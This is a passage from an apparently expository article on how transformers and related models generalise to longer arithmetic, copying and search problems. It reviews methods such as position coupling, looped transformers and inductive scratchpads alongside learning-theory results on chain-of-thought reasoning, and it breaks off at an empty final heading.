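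Copying long texts is hard for transformers, so the researchers used a position scheme called Hard-ALiBi that had worked well for copying. Each layer of their 150-million-parameter model has 16 attention heads, which are separate attention mechanisms that run side by side. Hard-ALiBi restricts some of the heads to the last m tokens by adding a number b[i,j] to the match between positions i and j:

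b[i,j] = 0 if j > i − m, and −∞ otherwise

A value of −∞ makes the attention weight zero. For addition, six heads could attend only to the last 1 to 6 tokens, while the other ten could attend to everything but had no position embeddings. The restricted heads can identify the last few tokens, and the others can find the same short sequence in an earlier tape and copy what comes next. The researchers proved that a program of this kind can simulate a Turing machine for many steps, provided that no such sequence occurs twice in the input or while the machine processes it.

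| Task | Longest in training | Length in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 50 digits | 100 digits | 98% |
| Multiplication by a one-digit number | 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Multiplication by a three-digit number | 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Gradient descent on a small regression problem | 50 data points | 80 data points | 95% |

In principle, the format works for any algorithm. To test this, the researchers generated ten random Turing machines and trained transformers to predict the next tape. The predictions were almost perfect on tapes two to three times longer than those in training. However, the test covered only single steps, and the researchers acknowledge that errors might build up when a model runs a whole program.

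At test time, the model sees only the most recent 500 tokens, the length of its training context, so the results also don't show that a model can generalise with its full history in view. By a rough count, a 100-digit sum takes about 15,000 tokens in this format, with 100 to 200 tokens per tape, so the window holds two to five tapes and the original question drops out within the first few steps. The window hides nearly all the earlier steps, though the restriction is looser than in an inductive scratchpad because a few older tapes stay visible and the cut can fall in the middle of a tape.

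### A fixed memory with a pointer

Unlike a transformer, a state-space model keeps no growing record of the text. It carries the state in a fixed-size memory that it updates after every token. Its next output depends only on that memory, and the model can't look back at earlier tokens.

In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) proved that a model with a fixed-size memory must eventually fail on tasks whose number of possible answers keeps growing. The group includes three of the inductive scratchpad's inventors and a senior author of the work on Turing Programs. A memory of b bits has at most 2^b possible contents, and everything the model writes after reading the question depends on those contents. Sums of two n-digit numbers have on the order of 10^n possible answers, so for large enough n the memory cannot distinguish them all. Writing out more steps doesn't help,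 because those steps depend on the same memory.

The theorem also covers transformers that see only a fixed window. With a 500-token window, the Turing Program for addition would probably stop working at around 250 digits, when a single tape no longer fits.

An external memory removes this limit if the model can consult it repeatedly. For arithmetic, Malach and colleagues gave their models pointers into the stored text. A model can create a pointer, move it one token left or right, and read the token there. The stored text includes the question and everything the model has written as a thought or an answer, but not its commands or the tokens they return. The model can therefore always retrieve earlier material, but only one token at a time.

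With this tool, the state-space model Mamba learned addition from numbers of up to 5 digits and then added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. After training on up to 10 digits, it also perfectly multiplied 1,000-digit numbers by one- and two-digit numbers. A solution counted as correct only if every step matched the intended algorithm. Without written steps, without the tool, or with only one use of the tool, the models generalised little or not at all.

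Mamba did much worse on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the number of moves grows exponentially with the number of disks. In the best of ten runs, it generalised from 8 disks in training to 12, with 49% accuracy.

Two transformers trained on the same solutions generalised poorly. One, based on the Mistral architecture, used a sliding window, which also limited its view of the past. It correctly answered 25% of problems that multiplied a 13-digit number by a one-digit number, and 33% of those that multiplied a 20-digit number by a two-digit number. A limited view is therefore not enough by itself, at least when the limit is set by a fixed distance rather than by where a state ends.

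Malach and colleagues also trained Mamba and a transformer called Pythia, each with 1.4 billion parameters, to fix a bug in programs of up to 16 files. Pythia was better on small programs when the two models imitated a real coding agent. On larger programs, Mamba kept more of its accuracy, but only if it had learned to alternate between running the code and editing a few files. It failed when it had learned to read all the files and then write all the changes at once.

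### Adding a thought to the next words

Thinking States is a method that keeps a transformer's attention to earlier text and adds a recurrent state. Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, divide the question into short chunks of tokens. After each chunk, a small extra network writes a thought in ordinary language. If the question begins with a coin showing heads and Alice then flips it, the thought is "tails". Another small network compresses the thought into a state S of fixed size, which the model adds to the vectors X of the next chunk:

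X̃[i] = X[i] + S[i]

The thought never becomes part of the main model's text. Only the latest state enters the next chunk directly, but the model can still attend to all the earlier chunks, whose vectors contain the effects of the states added to them.

Amos and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion parameters on problems with up to N operations, then tested them on problems with between N and 100 operations. The operations flipped a single state in the parity task and changed several interdependent variables in the harder task. All the models had reached 100% accuracy at the training lengths.

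| Task | Method | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Chain of thought | 12.35% | 38.12% | 64.38% |
| Parity | Thinking States | 98.37% | 99.02% | 100.00% |
| Variables | Chain of thought | 6.78% | 35.45% | 87.75% |
| Variables | Thinking States | 33.76% | 87.23% | 97.71% |

This is evidence against the idea that older states must be hidden. But the two methods differ in more than how they pass the state forward. A model with an ordinary chain of thought reads the whole question first, then has to find the next operation at every step. With Thinking States, the model updates the state while reading the operation, so it doesn't have to search. The training data also specify where in the question each thought belongs. These differences could explain much of the gain, since picking out the right input is one of the main difficulties on long problems.

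Thinking while reading can also make a model less accurate. On school-style maths problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 42.22% with Thinking States and 60.50% with chain of thought. In many of these problems, the question comes only in the last sentence, by which time the model may have worked out the wrong quantity. When Amos and colleagues repeated the final question at the start of the problems that the model had got wrong, overall accuracy rose to 48.65%.

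### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer does its step-by-step work inside the network, without needing to write out any steps. It applies the same block of layers many times before answering, so a longer problem can get more passes.

In the design of Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, each pass receives the vectors h from the last pass and the original input e:

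h[t+1] = B(h[t] + e)

Here B is the repeated block. This is close to the inductive rule s[i+1] = g(Q, s[i]), with the input as the question Q and the vectors as the state s[i]. Earlier passes are no longer visible, but the state contains a vector for every input token, so it can carry a lot of information forward, including about earlier passes.

The training data include only the final answer and the number of passes, not the intermediate steps. Parity takes one pass per bit, so the block has to produce the right answer after five passes for a five-bit string and after six for a six-bit string. This encourages it to learn one reusable step. After training on strings of up to about 20 bits, the model was almost perfect on strings of more than 40. It also outperformed ordinary transformers on longer copying and binary addition problems.

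In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) examined how such models work and why they eventually fail. In one task, the model gets a starting entity and a list of relations to follow, and must name the final entity. Fan and colleagues' design stores the current entity at the position where the model will give its answer, and overwrites it on each pass. After training on inputs of up to 12 tokens, the model could follow somewhat longer lists but failed on much longer ones.

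The stored state seemed to be at fault. On inputs of length 30, the model took the next step correctly only 5.5% of the time between steps 12 and 19. Replacing its state with the corresponding state from an input of length 20 raised this accuracy to 83.6%. The model could still apply the rule, but the longer input had damaged the state it was working from.

Another looped design receives the input only once and leaves each intermediate entity at a different position. These entities can remain readable inside the network after they stop being useful. In one test, the researchers could still identify an old entity 96.9% of the time, but a score for how well the network could take the next step from it had fallen from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding a particular vector to the old state raised the score to 0.698. The network seems to have learned to distinguish fresh states from old ones without a mask.

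However, a looped model may answer correctly without following the intended steps. On some tasks where different intermediate states can lead to the same answer, Liang and colleagues found models that generalised to longer problems even though many of the expected states were hard to find.

### Giving every pass a definite job

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined looping with supervised steps in *PAR* (Progress-Aligned Recurrence). They split the 24 layers of a pretrained 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model into three groups of eight. The first group encodes the question, the middle group repeats, and the last group turns the result into an answer. Each pass of the middle group receives the encoded question and the vectors from the previous pass, but nothing directly from earlier passes.

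During training, pass k has to predict the state after the first k operations. After each pass, the method also rescales the vectors to the size they had after the first pass:

s[k] ← s[k] · rms(s[1]) / rms(s[k])

The function rms (root mean square) measures the typical size of the numbers in a vector. Without this adjustment, small changes in size can build up over hundreds of passes.

In the main task, five boxes contain five different items, and each move swaps two of them or does nothing. An answer counts as correct only if the model names the contents of every box. After training on up to 32 moves, the model was right 95.5% of the time on 512 moves, averaged over six runs. With an ordinary chain of thought, the same pretrained model was perfect at 32 moves, but its accuracy fell to 35.6% at 64, 3.1% at 128 and 0.8% at 512. Guessing would also give 0.8%, since five items can be arranged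 in 120 ways.

Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the method and tested it on a version of the task that asks about only one box. The full method, trained on up to 16 moves, still worked at 256 moves in all three runs. Without the rescaling, accuracy fell halfway to chance before the problems were twice as long as in training, even though the model had the same supervised steps and still saw only the last pass. Supervising the steps and hiding the history are therefore not enough when the state is a set of vectors that can drift. An inductive scratchpad avoids this drift because the model turns each state into tokens and reads them again. When the model kept the rescaling but was trained only on final answers, one of three runs reached eight times the training length, and the other two did much worse.

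On larger versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the best runs were still perfect at 256 moves, but the averages across runs ranged from 57.8% to 80.7%. The method didn't generalise to three times the training length on a graph task in which the search spreads in several directions at once. Wang and colleagues think this is because the task has no single sequence of states for the passes to follow.

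### Position numbers that match the steps

The strongest evidence that earlier steps don't need to be hidden comes from position coupling, which gives related tokens the same position number. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) combines it with an ordinary scratchpad, in which every earlier step stays visible.

For the parity of 0101, the scratchpad contains the running parities 0110. Each bit in the question has the same position number as the running parity up to that bit. To write a new parity, the model needs only the matching bit and the previous parity, and the position numbers help it find both. With this method, the model was almost perfect on strings of up to 100 bits. With the same scratchpad, a model without position embeddings and one with a relative scheme called FIRE did well only up to about 35 bits.

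All three models could see every earlier step, so the gain came entirely from the position information. The position reset may therefore account for part of the inductive scratchpad's gains too.

Cho and colleagues also trained models to add several numbers. The scratchpad contains the running total after each number, with the digits reversed. For 57 + 48 + 96, the text is:

`057+048+096=000>750>501>102`

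Each token has two position numbers. One matches digits of the same significance, and the other matches each number in the question with a running total. Training problems had two to ten numbers of up to ten digits each. A small model with two layers and two attention heads per layer then added up to 30 numbers of up to 30 digits, with a median accuracy of at least 90.0% at every combination of count and length. The largest problems require 1,023 correct tokens in a row. With the same scratchpad but no position embeddings, or with FIRE, models failed completely on 13 numbers of 13 digits.

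Multiplication needed a longer scratchpad and three position numbers per token. After training on numbers of up to 10 digits, the models multiplied numbers of up to 20 digits by numbers of up to 15 digits with a median accuracy of at least 78.55%.

Cho and colleagues also measured where a one-layer model attended. In most steps, each head focused on no more than two tokens, one in the question and one in the scratchpad. The rest of the history was visible but got little attention. Without a scratchpad, a model tried to attend to the relevant digit of all eleven numbers at once.

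The designer has to know the task's structure well enough to choose the position numbers, and has to set the largest number in advance. Random starting points during training ensure that the model learns all the numbers. The maximum limits problem length in much the same way as Abbe and colleagues' fixed input frame.

*The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) describes a way to relax the first requirement by having the model predict each new token's position number, so that the numbers can depend on the input. The paper's theory also helps to explain why distance need not matter. It identifies two properties that affect length generalisation: sparsity (each new token depends on only a few earlier ones) and locality (those tokens are close by). Position coupling removes the strict need for locality, because two distant tokens can have the same or neighbouring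 position numbers.

### Training on the model's own answers

Self-improvement extends the training data without changing the transformer or which text it can attend to. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, relied on the fact that a model can often solve problems slightly longer than those it has trained on. In each round, the model answers 50,000 slightly harder problems, then trains on its own answers along with the older data.

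The model had 14 million parameters and no position embeddings. Its training started with correct answers for numbers of up to 16 digits, and it learned to add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly when the digits were in reverse order. It wrote no intermediate steps, so the only earlier output it could see was the answer digits it had already written.

Wrong answers can ruin the process because each round builds on the last. Addition in the normal digit order collapsed after a few rounds until the researchers began discarding answers that were much shorter than others in the same batch. With this filter, a model that started from 10 digits reached 70 digits at more than 98% accuracy.

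For multiplication, the model writes out its working, all of which stays visible. Lee and colleagues also trained five models in parallel and kept an answer only if at least four agreed on it. Starting from 5-digit numbers, the models became almost perfect at multiplying two 9-digit numbers. In mazes with a fixed number of nodes, a similar vote among three models extended the paths from 9 steps to 30, a similar kind of increase to the one in the cycle experiment.

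These models do not generalise in the strict sense used for the other methods, since every round adds longer problems to the training data, though nobody supplies the correct answers. The method shows that an ordinary transformer can extend its own range to longer problems without hiding earlier steps, provided that it can keep training and filter out most of its mistakes.

### Locality, recurrence or neither

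The table shows where each method keeps its state and what the model can use when it computes the next one.

| Method | What carries the state | What else the model can see |
|---|---|---|
| Turing Programs | The latest written tape | The last 500 tokens, including a few older tapes |
| State-space models with tools | A fixed-size memory and stored text | Nothing directly, but it can fetch any stored token |
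| Thinking States | A fixed-size state added to the next chunk | All earlier chunks and the effects of their states |
| Looped transformers, including PAR | The vectors from the previous pass | The question |
| Position coupling with a scratchpad | The written steps | Everything |
| Self-improvement | The written steps or partial answer | Everything |

Turing Programs rely on locality, in the restricted attention heads and in the sliding window. State-space models and looped transformers rely on recurrence, and most looped designs apply a rule very similar to the inductive scratchpad's. Thinking States also uses recurrence but doesn't hide the past. Position coupling and self-improvement need neither a recurrent state nor a limit on what the model can see.

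Length generalisation in arithmetic therefore doesn't require hiding earlier steps. The methods that leave them visible need something the inductive scratchpad doesn't, either position numbers that point to the right tokens or further training on longer problems. Even with all earlier steps visible, the position-coupled model that Cho and colleagues examined used only a few tokens at each step, which is the behaviour a mask is meant to enforce.

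## Why would forgetting earlier steps improve generalisation?

The position-coupled model learned to ignore most of its history without a mask, so hiding old steps is not the only way to generalise. Hiding them may still make the right rule easier to learn. A model that cannot see its history cannot base its behaviour on the number of steps taken, and all its training steps are examples of one function. A long problem may also consist entirely of steps like those in its training data. Theory supports each of these arguments, but much of it concerns models that see their whole history, so it supports the inductive scratchpad only indirectly.

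### No way to count the steps

With a full scratchpad, a model can count its steps from the separators or the position numbers, so in the cycle experiment it could have learned to stop after a fixed number of steps. With an inductive scratchpad and a position reset, the model can't tell how many steps came before the current state unless the state itself includes that information. Abbe and colleagues explain their results by saying that the model learns only the transition function, which doesn't depend on the number of steps.

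A model can still infer the number of steps taken from the state. In the parity format, the pointer moves right with every bit, so a high pointer value usually means that many steps have passed, although the random gaps make this less reliable. The model can also see from the question how long the problem is, and could learn to treat long questions differently.

An older experiment removed the step count from a network that had no position numbers. *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (Cai, Shin and Song, 2017) used the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, a recurrent network that learns to run a program by calling smaller subprograms. The network reads a few values through pointers and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates after every action. The hidden state resets to zero each time the network calls a subprogram.

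The usual addition program is a loop that adds one column, moves the pointers left and repeats. The network's hidden state lasts for the whole loop, so it can come to depend on the number of columns. Cai and colleagues rewrote the training examples so that the program calls itself after each column. Every column then starts with an empty hidden state, while the digits, carry and pointers remain available outside the network.

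They did the same for bubble sort, which repeatedly goes through a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. The training lists had at most two numbers. The table gives the accuracy on 30 random lists of each length.

| Version of the program | 2 numbers | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 8 numbers | 90 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loops | 100% | 6.7% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| One loop made recursive | 100% | 23% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
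| All three loops made recursive | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the middle version, the hidden state restarts for each sweep but not within one. The number of actions in a sweep still depends on the length of the list, and this was enough to harm generalisation.

A position reset can't explain this gain, because a recurrent network has no position embeddings to reset. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of forgetting, because the rewritten examples also change which calls the network has to make. Forgetting also wasn't always necessary. After training on sums of up to three digits, both the recursive and ordinary versions could add numbers of 5,000 digits. When Cai and colleagues cut the training set to five one-digit sums, only the recursive version could add long numbers made up of those digit pairs.

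### One function with many examples

A thousand problems of 20 steps each contain 20,000 examples of the transition function g. If each step followed its own rule, the same data would contain 1,000 examples of each of 20 rules, and no examples of the rule for step 21.

A transformer with a full scratchpad also trains on 20,000 steps and uses the same weights for all of them. But its input at step 12 includes eleven earlier states, so it can learn to behave differently there than at step 2. Hiding the history forces it to fit all 20,000 steps with one function of the question and the current state. (The examples are less varied than their number suggests, because 20 of them share each question.)

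Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a shared function is worth. In their model, a function f reads all the text so far and writes one token, and the same f writes all T tokens of the solution. The learner has to find f, or something close to it, in a known set F of candidates. If F is finite, it is enough to choose any candidate that fits m training problems, where

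m = (2/ε)·(log |F| + log(1/δ))

Here |F| is the number of candidate functions, ε is the acceptable error rate on new problems, and δ is the acceptable chance that learning fails. The formula does not include the length T because every step uses the same function f. With a million candidates, a 1% error rate and a 5% chance of failure, about 3,400 problems are enough for either 20 steps or 2,000. If each of 20 steps could have its own function from the same set, the formula would give about 56,000 problems.

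Most interesting sets of functions are infinite. Joshi and colleagues measure their size by the VC dimension D, the largest number of inputs on which the functions in the set can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. For tokens that are 0 or 1, the number of problems needed is then, up to a constant factor, at most

(D·log T·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

if the training data include the steps. Going from 20 steps to 400 only doubles log T. With final answers alone, the number can grow in proportion to T, and Joshi and colleagues constructed sets of functions for which no learning method avoids this. Linear growth is also unavoidable in general if every step has its own function, even when the steps are in the training data.

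The logarithm comes from counting the different ways f could behave. With the steps visible, m solutions contain mT places where f writes a token. A set of functions with VC dimension D can behave in at most about (emT/D)^D different ways on mT inputs, where e is 2.718…, and the logarithm of this number grows with D·log T.

Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, removed even the logarithm. Their method trains several models on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote on each token. Most models must be right at each step, but no single model has to be right at every step. The number of training problems then doesn't depend on T, and the number of models, about log₂(2T/δ), grows slowly. For a 5% chance of failure (δ = 0.05), 50 steps take 11 models and 500 steps take 15. A solution with even one wrong token counts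 as a failure.

These theorems explain why long solutions need not be hard to learn from, but they do not predict length generalisation. They assume that one function in the set produces every solution without error, and that the training and test problems come from the same source. They also assume that T is fixed, so they do not guarantee that a model trained on 20-step solutions will be accurate on 21-step ones.

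In this framework, f can read everything written so far. Forgetting the earlier steps can help by shrinking the set of candidate functions. Functions that use only the question and the last state are a subset of those that can use the full text, and a subset never has a larger VC dimension. If the true rule is memoryless, it is still in the smaller set.

### When all the transitions are the same

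Wang, Dong and Lei (2026) asked how much it matters whether every step follows the same rule in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*. They model a problem as T random moves among k states. A table of probabilities governs each move, and the right answer is the most likely final state.

The model gets n sample runs in its context. Without a chain of thought, the context includes only the start and end of each run, so the model counts how often each ending follows each start and predicts the most frequent one. With a chain of thought, the context includes every move, so the model counts moves in the same way and predicts the answer one step at a time. In the formulas below, Θ means "equal up to a constant factor", and δ is again the chance of failure.

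Without a chain of thought, the number of runs needed is

n = Θ( log(k/δ) / (μ·Δ_end²) )

where μ is the probability of the rarest starting state and Δ_end is the smallest gap in probability between the most likely final state and any other.

With a chain of thought and the same table at every step, it is

n = Θ( [1/(T·π·Δ_step²·r) + 1/(T·π²·r²)]·log(k/δ) ), with r = 1 − χ/(T·π·γ)

Δ_step is the corresponding gap for a single move, and π is the share of time that a very long run spends in its least visited state. The correction r accounts for the run's starting point, which may be untypical (χ measures how untypical) and whose influence takes time to fade (γ measures how fast). For long runs, r is close to 1.

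If the tables differ from step to step, the number is

n = Θ( log(T·k/δ) / (q·Δ_step²) )

where q is the probability of the rarest state at any step, and Δ_step is now the smallest gap in any of the tables.

When every step uses the same transition table, each run gives T observations of it, which cuts the number of runs needed by a factor of order T. When the tables differ, each run gives only one observation of each, and the model has to get all T tables right, which adds the log T. A chain of thought may still help in that case, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

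Forgetting earlier steps can help because single moves are often easier to predict than whole runs. Suppose there are two states and each move has an 80% chance of staying put. After one move, the gap between the probabilities of being in the starting state and the other state is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. After two moves, the chance of being in the starting state is 68%, so the gap is 0.36, and after ten moves it is about 0.006. The number of runs needed depends on the square of the gap. This advantage disappears in parity and addition, where every step has one correct result, so the gap is 1 for both single moves and whole runs.

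The result is a poor explanation of the inductive scratchpad. Wang, Dong and Lei analysed counting from examples in the context, not a transformer trained with its history masked. They also use "identical" in a narrower sense than the definition of g does. In parity, a 1 flips the running parity and a 0 leaves it alone, so the transitions differ between steps even though one rule g covers both. Adding the pointer and the bit to the state doesn't make the theorem apply, because the pointer never moves back. No state then occurs twice in a run, π is zero, and there are no repeated transitions to count together. A network has to recognise that the same rule applies at pointer 7 and pointer 41, which a table of counts cannot do.

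Their experiments with language models are at least consistent with this. In one, the model was given examples of questions such as "the third largest city in the second largest state", where each ranking was by population or by area. Chain of thought helped more when both rankings used the same criterion. In a synthetic test with noisy arithmetic rules, it also helped more when both steps used the same rule, and when the rules differed, it sometimes didn't help. Both tests had only two steps, so they can't show whether the gain grows with T.

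### Old steps in a longer chain

If a model writes the correct next state for every pair (Q, s) of question and current state that can occur, it solves problems of every length. This follows by induction, because the first state is correct and each correct state leads to another. Generalisation depends on whether the pairs in the test resemble those in training. The length of the chain matters only if it introduces new kinds of pairs.

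Cai and colleagues used this argument to prove particular trained networks correct. In recursive addition, each call handles one column and takes a bounded number of actions. Two digits and an incoming carry have only 200 combinations. The researchers worked out every sequence of inputs that the correct program could receive within a call, wrote a set of problems that contained them all, and checked the network's actions on each. Longer sums consist of the same calls, so passing the check proves that the network is correct at every length. Their networks passed for addition, topological sort (ordering the nodes of a graph so that every arrow points forwards), quicksort and a variant of bubble sort. Some of the checked cases were not in the training data.

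The ordinary loop can't be checked this way. Its hidden state can take new values with every extra column, so every length would need its own test.

The proof depends on the network reading little at a time, and Cai and colleagues note that it becomes impractical for inputs such as handwritten digits or speech. It would also be impractical for an inductive scratchpad, because the transformer can attend to the whole question at every step. A row of 60 positions that each hold 0, 1 or a blank has about 4 × 10²⁸ versions, which is too many to check. The model has to learn which part of the question matters and ignore the rest.

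### Finding the right part of the question

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether training produces this selective attention. Its questions consist of clauses such as b = g₁(a) and c = g₂(b), where each g is an action that changes a value. Given the value of a, the model writes the value of b, then of c, and so on, while all the earlier answers stay visible. For each new answer, the model has to find the clause with the next action and the clause with the current value.

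The researchers proved that a one-layer transformer without position embeddings can learn this by gradient descent from problems with one and two steps. How far it generalises depends on the actions. If exactly one action leads from any value to any other, as with rotations of a six-position dial, the model can handle up to about d^a steps, where d is the size of the vocabulary and a is a constant between 0 and 1. If the actions include every possible rearrangement of the values, the theorem guarantees only a doubling of the number of steps.

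The difference comes from mistakes that give the right answer by chance. Five values have 120 rearrangements, and 24 of them send any given value to any other. A model that attends to the wrong clause will therefore often get the right answer, so training puts less pressure on it to attend to the correct one.

Imperfect focus does little harm on short problems and a lot on long ones. For the dial, if ε[L] is the share of attention that goes to irrelevant clauses in a problem with L steps, Huang and colleagues show that

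ε[L] ≤ cL / (cL + 1/ε[2])

for some constant c. With c = 1 and 0.1% of attention misplaced after training on two steps, the limit is 1% for 10 steps and 50% for 1,000.

In the experiments, a model trained on 5-step problems was almost perfect at up to 160 steps with the rotations, but did not generalise nearly as far with the rearrangements. Training it on its own answers to rearrangement problems of 10, 20 and then 40 steps made it generalise as far as it had with the rotations.

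The proof makes several simplifying assumptions. Each clause enters the network as one ready-made vector, no variable occurs in two places in the chain, and training adjusts the attention only after the rest of the network has learned a single step. Most of the attention weights are fixed at zero. The theorem's accuracy result also assumes that earlier answers are correct, although in the experiments the model builds on its own answers.

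We can also use this theory to estimate the effect of hiding old answers. At the last step of a problem with L steps, the model sees L clauses in the question and L earlier values but needs only one of each, so the other 2L − 2 are distractors. Hiding the earlier values it doesn't need would leave L − 1 distractors, half as many. This would reduce the dilution but not stop it, because the question still gets longer as L grows.

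Forgetting earlier steps should help more when the states are long and the question is short. In Abbe and colleagues' parity format, a full scratchpad would hold nearly 400 tokens of old states by the end of a 50-bit problem, while the question takes up about 60. Hiding the old states then removes most of the tokens competing for attention. This might partly explain why forgetting seems to help more on some tasks than on others, though nobody appears to have tested it.

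### A familiar step in an unfamiliar question

The argument from familiar pairs is weakest when Q itself differs from the training inputs. In the parity test, for example, the pointer's moves remain familiar, but a row of 60 holding 55 bits has only five blanks, whereas every training row had at least 30.

A model that had learned g exactly would not be affected, but a trained network only approximates g, and its training did not require it to be accurate on rows like these. Hiding the old states makes no difference to this problem. The problem may be why results at 55 bits depended on the random seed, although small errors over 56 states could have the same effect.

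The cycle task changes the question much less, since the graph keeps its size and every node still has one edge in and one edge out. Each step requires only the edge that leaves the current node, so the argument should work best in this experiment.

### Errors still add up

Errors accumulate over steps just as they do over tokens. If each step is right with probability p and errors are independent, all k steps are right with probability p^k. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the probability that every step is right is 95% for 50 steps and 61% for 500. To reach 95% at 500 steps, the model could make only about one error per 10,000 steps.

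A high score on short problems does not guarantee a high score on long ones. By the same calculation, a model that solves 99% of 20-step problems would solve 78% of 500-step problems if its error rate per step stayed the same.

Real errors are rarely independent. If they cluster in a few difficult questions, more of the other problems come out entirely right, and the formula is too pessimistic. Some errors also cancel out. In parity, a second wrong flip undoes the first, so if every error flips the parity and leaves the pointer alone, the final answer is right with probability

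(1 + (2p − 1)^k) / 2

With 99.9% accuracy per step over 500 steps, this gives 68% instead of 61%. A wrong pointer is usually worse, because the model may skip a bit or count one twice, and nothing in the next state will show the error.

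## What is lost when earlier steps are forgotten?

An inductive scratchpad can keep everything if each state contains a copy of all the earlier ones. Any step-by-step computation is then memoryless, because the latest state includes the whole history. But the states keep getting longer. With 50 steps that each add 20 tokens, the last state has 1,000 tokens, and the model writes 25,500 tokens in total, compared with 1,000 in a full scratchpad. The restriction therefore matters only when states are kept short, which requires leaving something out.

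### What a state has to contain

A state is sufficient if, together with the question, it determines the remaining steps. So if two different histories end in the same state, the same continuation must be correct for both.

This requirement is weak because the question stays visible. Even "step 12" would be a sufficient state, since a powerful enough transition function could redo the first eleven steps from the question. But a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do that much work at once, which is why it needed a scratchpad. A useful state must therefore also keep the results the model can't quickly recompute, such as the running parity.

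### Searching a branching graph

When depth-first search reaches a dead end, it returns to the last node with an untried edge. The cycle task never requires a choice between edges, so the current node is a sufficient state.

Searching a branching graph requires more information than the question and the current node. Take six nodes with the edges A→B, A→C, B→D, B→E, C→F, D→A and E→D, and ask whether a path leads from A to F. A depth-first search that tries edges in that order visits A, B, D, B, E, B, A, C and F. It is at B three times, and the correct next node is D the first time, E the second and A the third. No function of only the question and the current node can give all three answers.

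The path from A doesn't settle the matter either, because it is A, B each time. The state must also list the nodes that the search has finished with:

| State | Path from A | Finished nodes | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| s[2] | A B | none | go to D |
| s[4] | A B | D | go to E |
| s[6] | A B | D E | step back to A |
| s[9] | A C F | B D E | answer yes |

The path serves as the stack, the list of nodes to return to. The visited nodes are the finished nodes plus those on the path. A visited node never leaves the state, so the state grows from one name to six, and the nine states contain 32 names in total. A full scratchpad could list only the nine moves, since the model can work out the path and the finished nodes from them.

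The gap widens quickly as the graph grows. A search that visits all 1,000 nodes of a larger graph takes about 2,000 states, which together contain at least a million names, while the list of moves would contain about 2,000.

The state can be shorter if the search can take longer. It could store just the current path and the last node the search stepped back from, which is enough to choose the next edge. But the search would then cover the same region again whenever a second route led there. A chain of 20 diamonds, where the path splits in two and rejoins 20 times, has only 61 nodes but about a million routes.

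A random walk needs even less memory. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025) compares language models with limited context to a classic result about such walks. If a graph's edges can be followed in both directions, a randomised machine can decide whether two nodes are connected using memory that grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes. The state holds only the current node and a step counter, but the walk may take millions of steps on a graph with 1,000 nodes and 2,000 edges. The amount a state must hold therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the question.

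The same issue affects the evidence from graph networks. In *Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning*, Jürß, Jayalath and Veličković (2023) point out that the CLRS-30 benchmark records every node's predecessor during depth-first search. From these pointers, the current node and each node's status, a network can always work out the next step. If the state includes only the current node's predecessor, the search can step back once and then gets stuck. Jürß and colleagues removed the extra pointers and gave the network a stack for saving and recovering earlier states.

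The 97% that Bohde and colleagues reported for ForgetNet on depth-first search is therefore a result about forgetting when the state is complete.

### Tokens in view and tokens written

Suppose a question has 100 tokens and the solution has 50 states of 20 tokens each. Leaving out separators, the costs are:

| | Full scratchpad | Inductive scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Most tokens in view | about 1,100 | about 140 |
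| Tokens written | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens processed a second time | 0 | 980 |
| Attention weights, per head and layer | about 600,000 | about 240,000 |

The 140 tokens are the question, the previous state and the new one. The 980 tokens are old states whose keys and values the model has to recompute once the states before them are removed. The visible text shrinks by a factor of eight, but the attention computation falls by a factor of only about 2.5.

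Even this comparison favours the inductive scratchpad, because it assumes that a full scratchpad would contain the same states. Suppose 15 of the 20 tokens in each step only repeat information from earlier steps. A full scratchpad could leave them out and write 5 tokens per step. It would end with 350 tokens in context, write a quarter as many tokens and compute only about 56,000 attention weights. The inductive scratchpad would still have the shorter context, but it would need more computation.

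In Abbe and colleagues' random-space format for addition, most of each state is an answer field that changes by one digit per step.

The model can also make a mistake each time it copies a token. If it copies 15 tokens per step, it copies about 750 over 50 steps. An error rate of one per 1,000 copied tokens would then spoil more than half of the solutions.

*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested how accurately leading models copy binary strings of 128 to about 4,000 digits and lists of 200 to 500 items. Every model became less accurate as the input got longer. The models did especially badly on strings with many repeated sections. On strings made by repeating a short pattern and flipping some digits at random, the models were less accurate when fewer digits were flipped.

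In *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026), frontier models copied random strings almost perfectly but failed on long runs of a single character. When asked to copy 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 wrote 79,984 in one case and 224 in another.

These strings are far longer than a 20-token state, so the results are mainly a concern for states that grow, as in graph search. They may also slightly favour hiding old states. A full scratchpad that rewrites its state at every step fills the context with near-duplicates, and a model that finds its place by matching text could continue from the wrong one. An inductive scratchpad keeps only one earlier state in view. This is a guess, because the experiments tested repetition within a single string.

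### How much computing power a short memory allows

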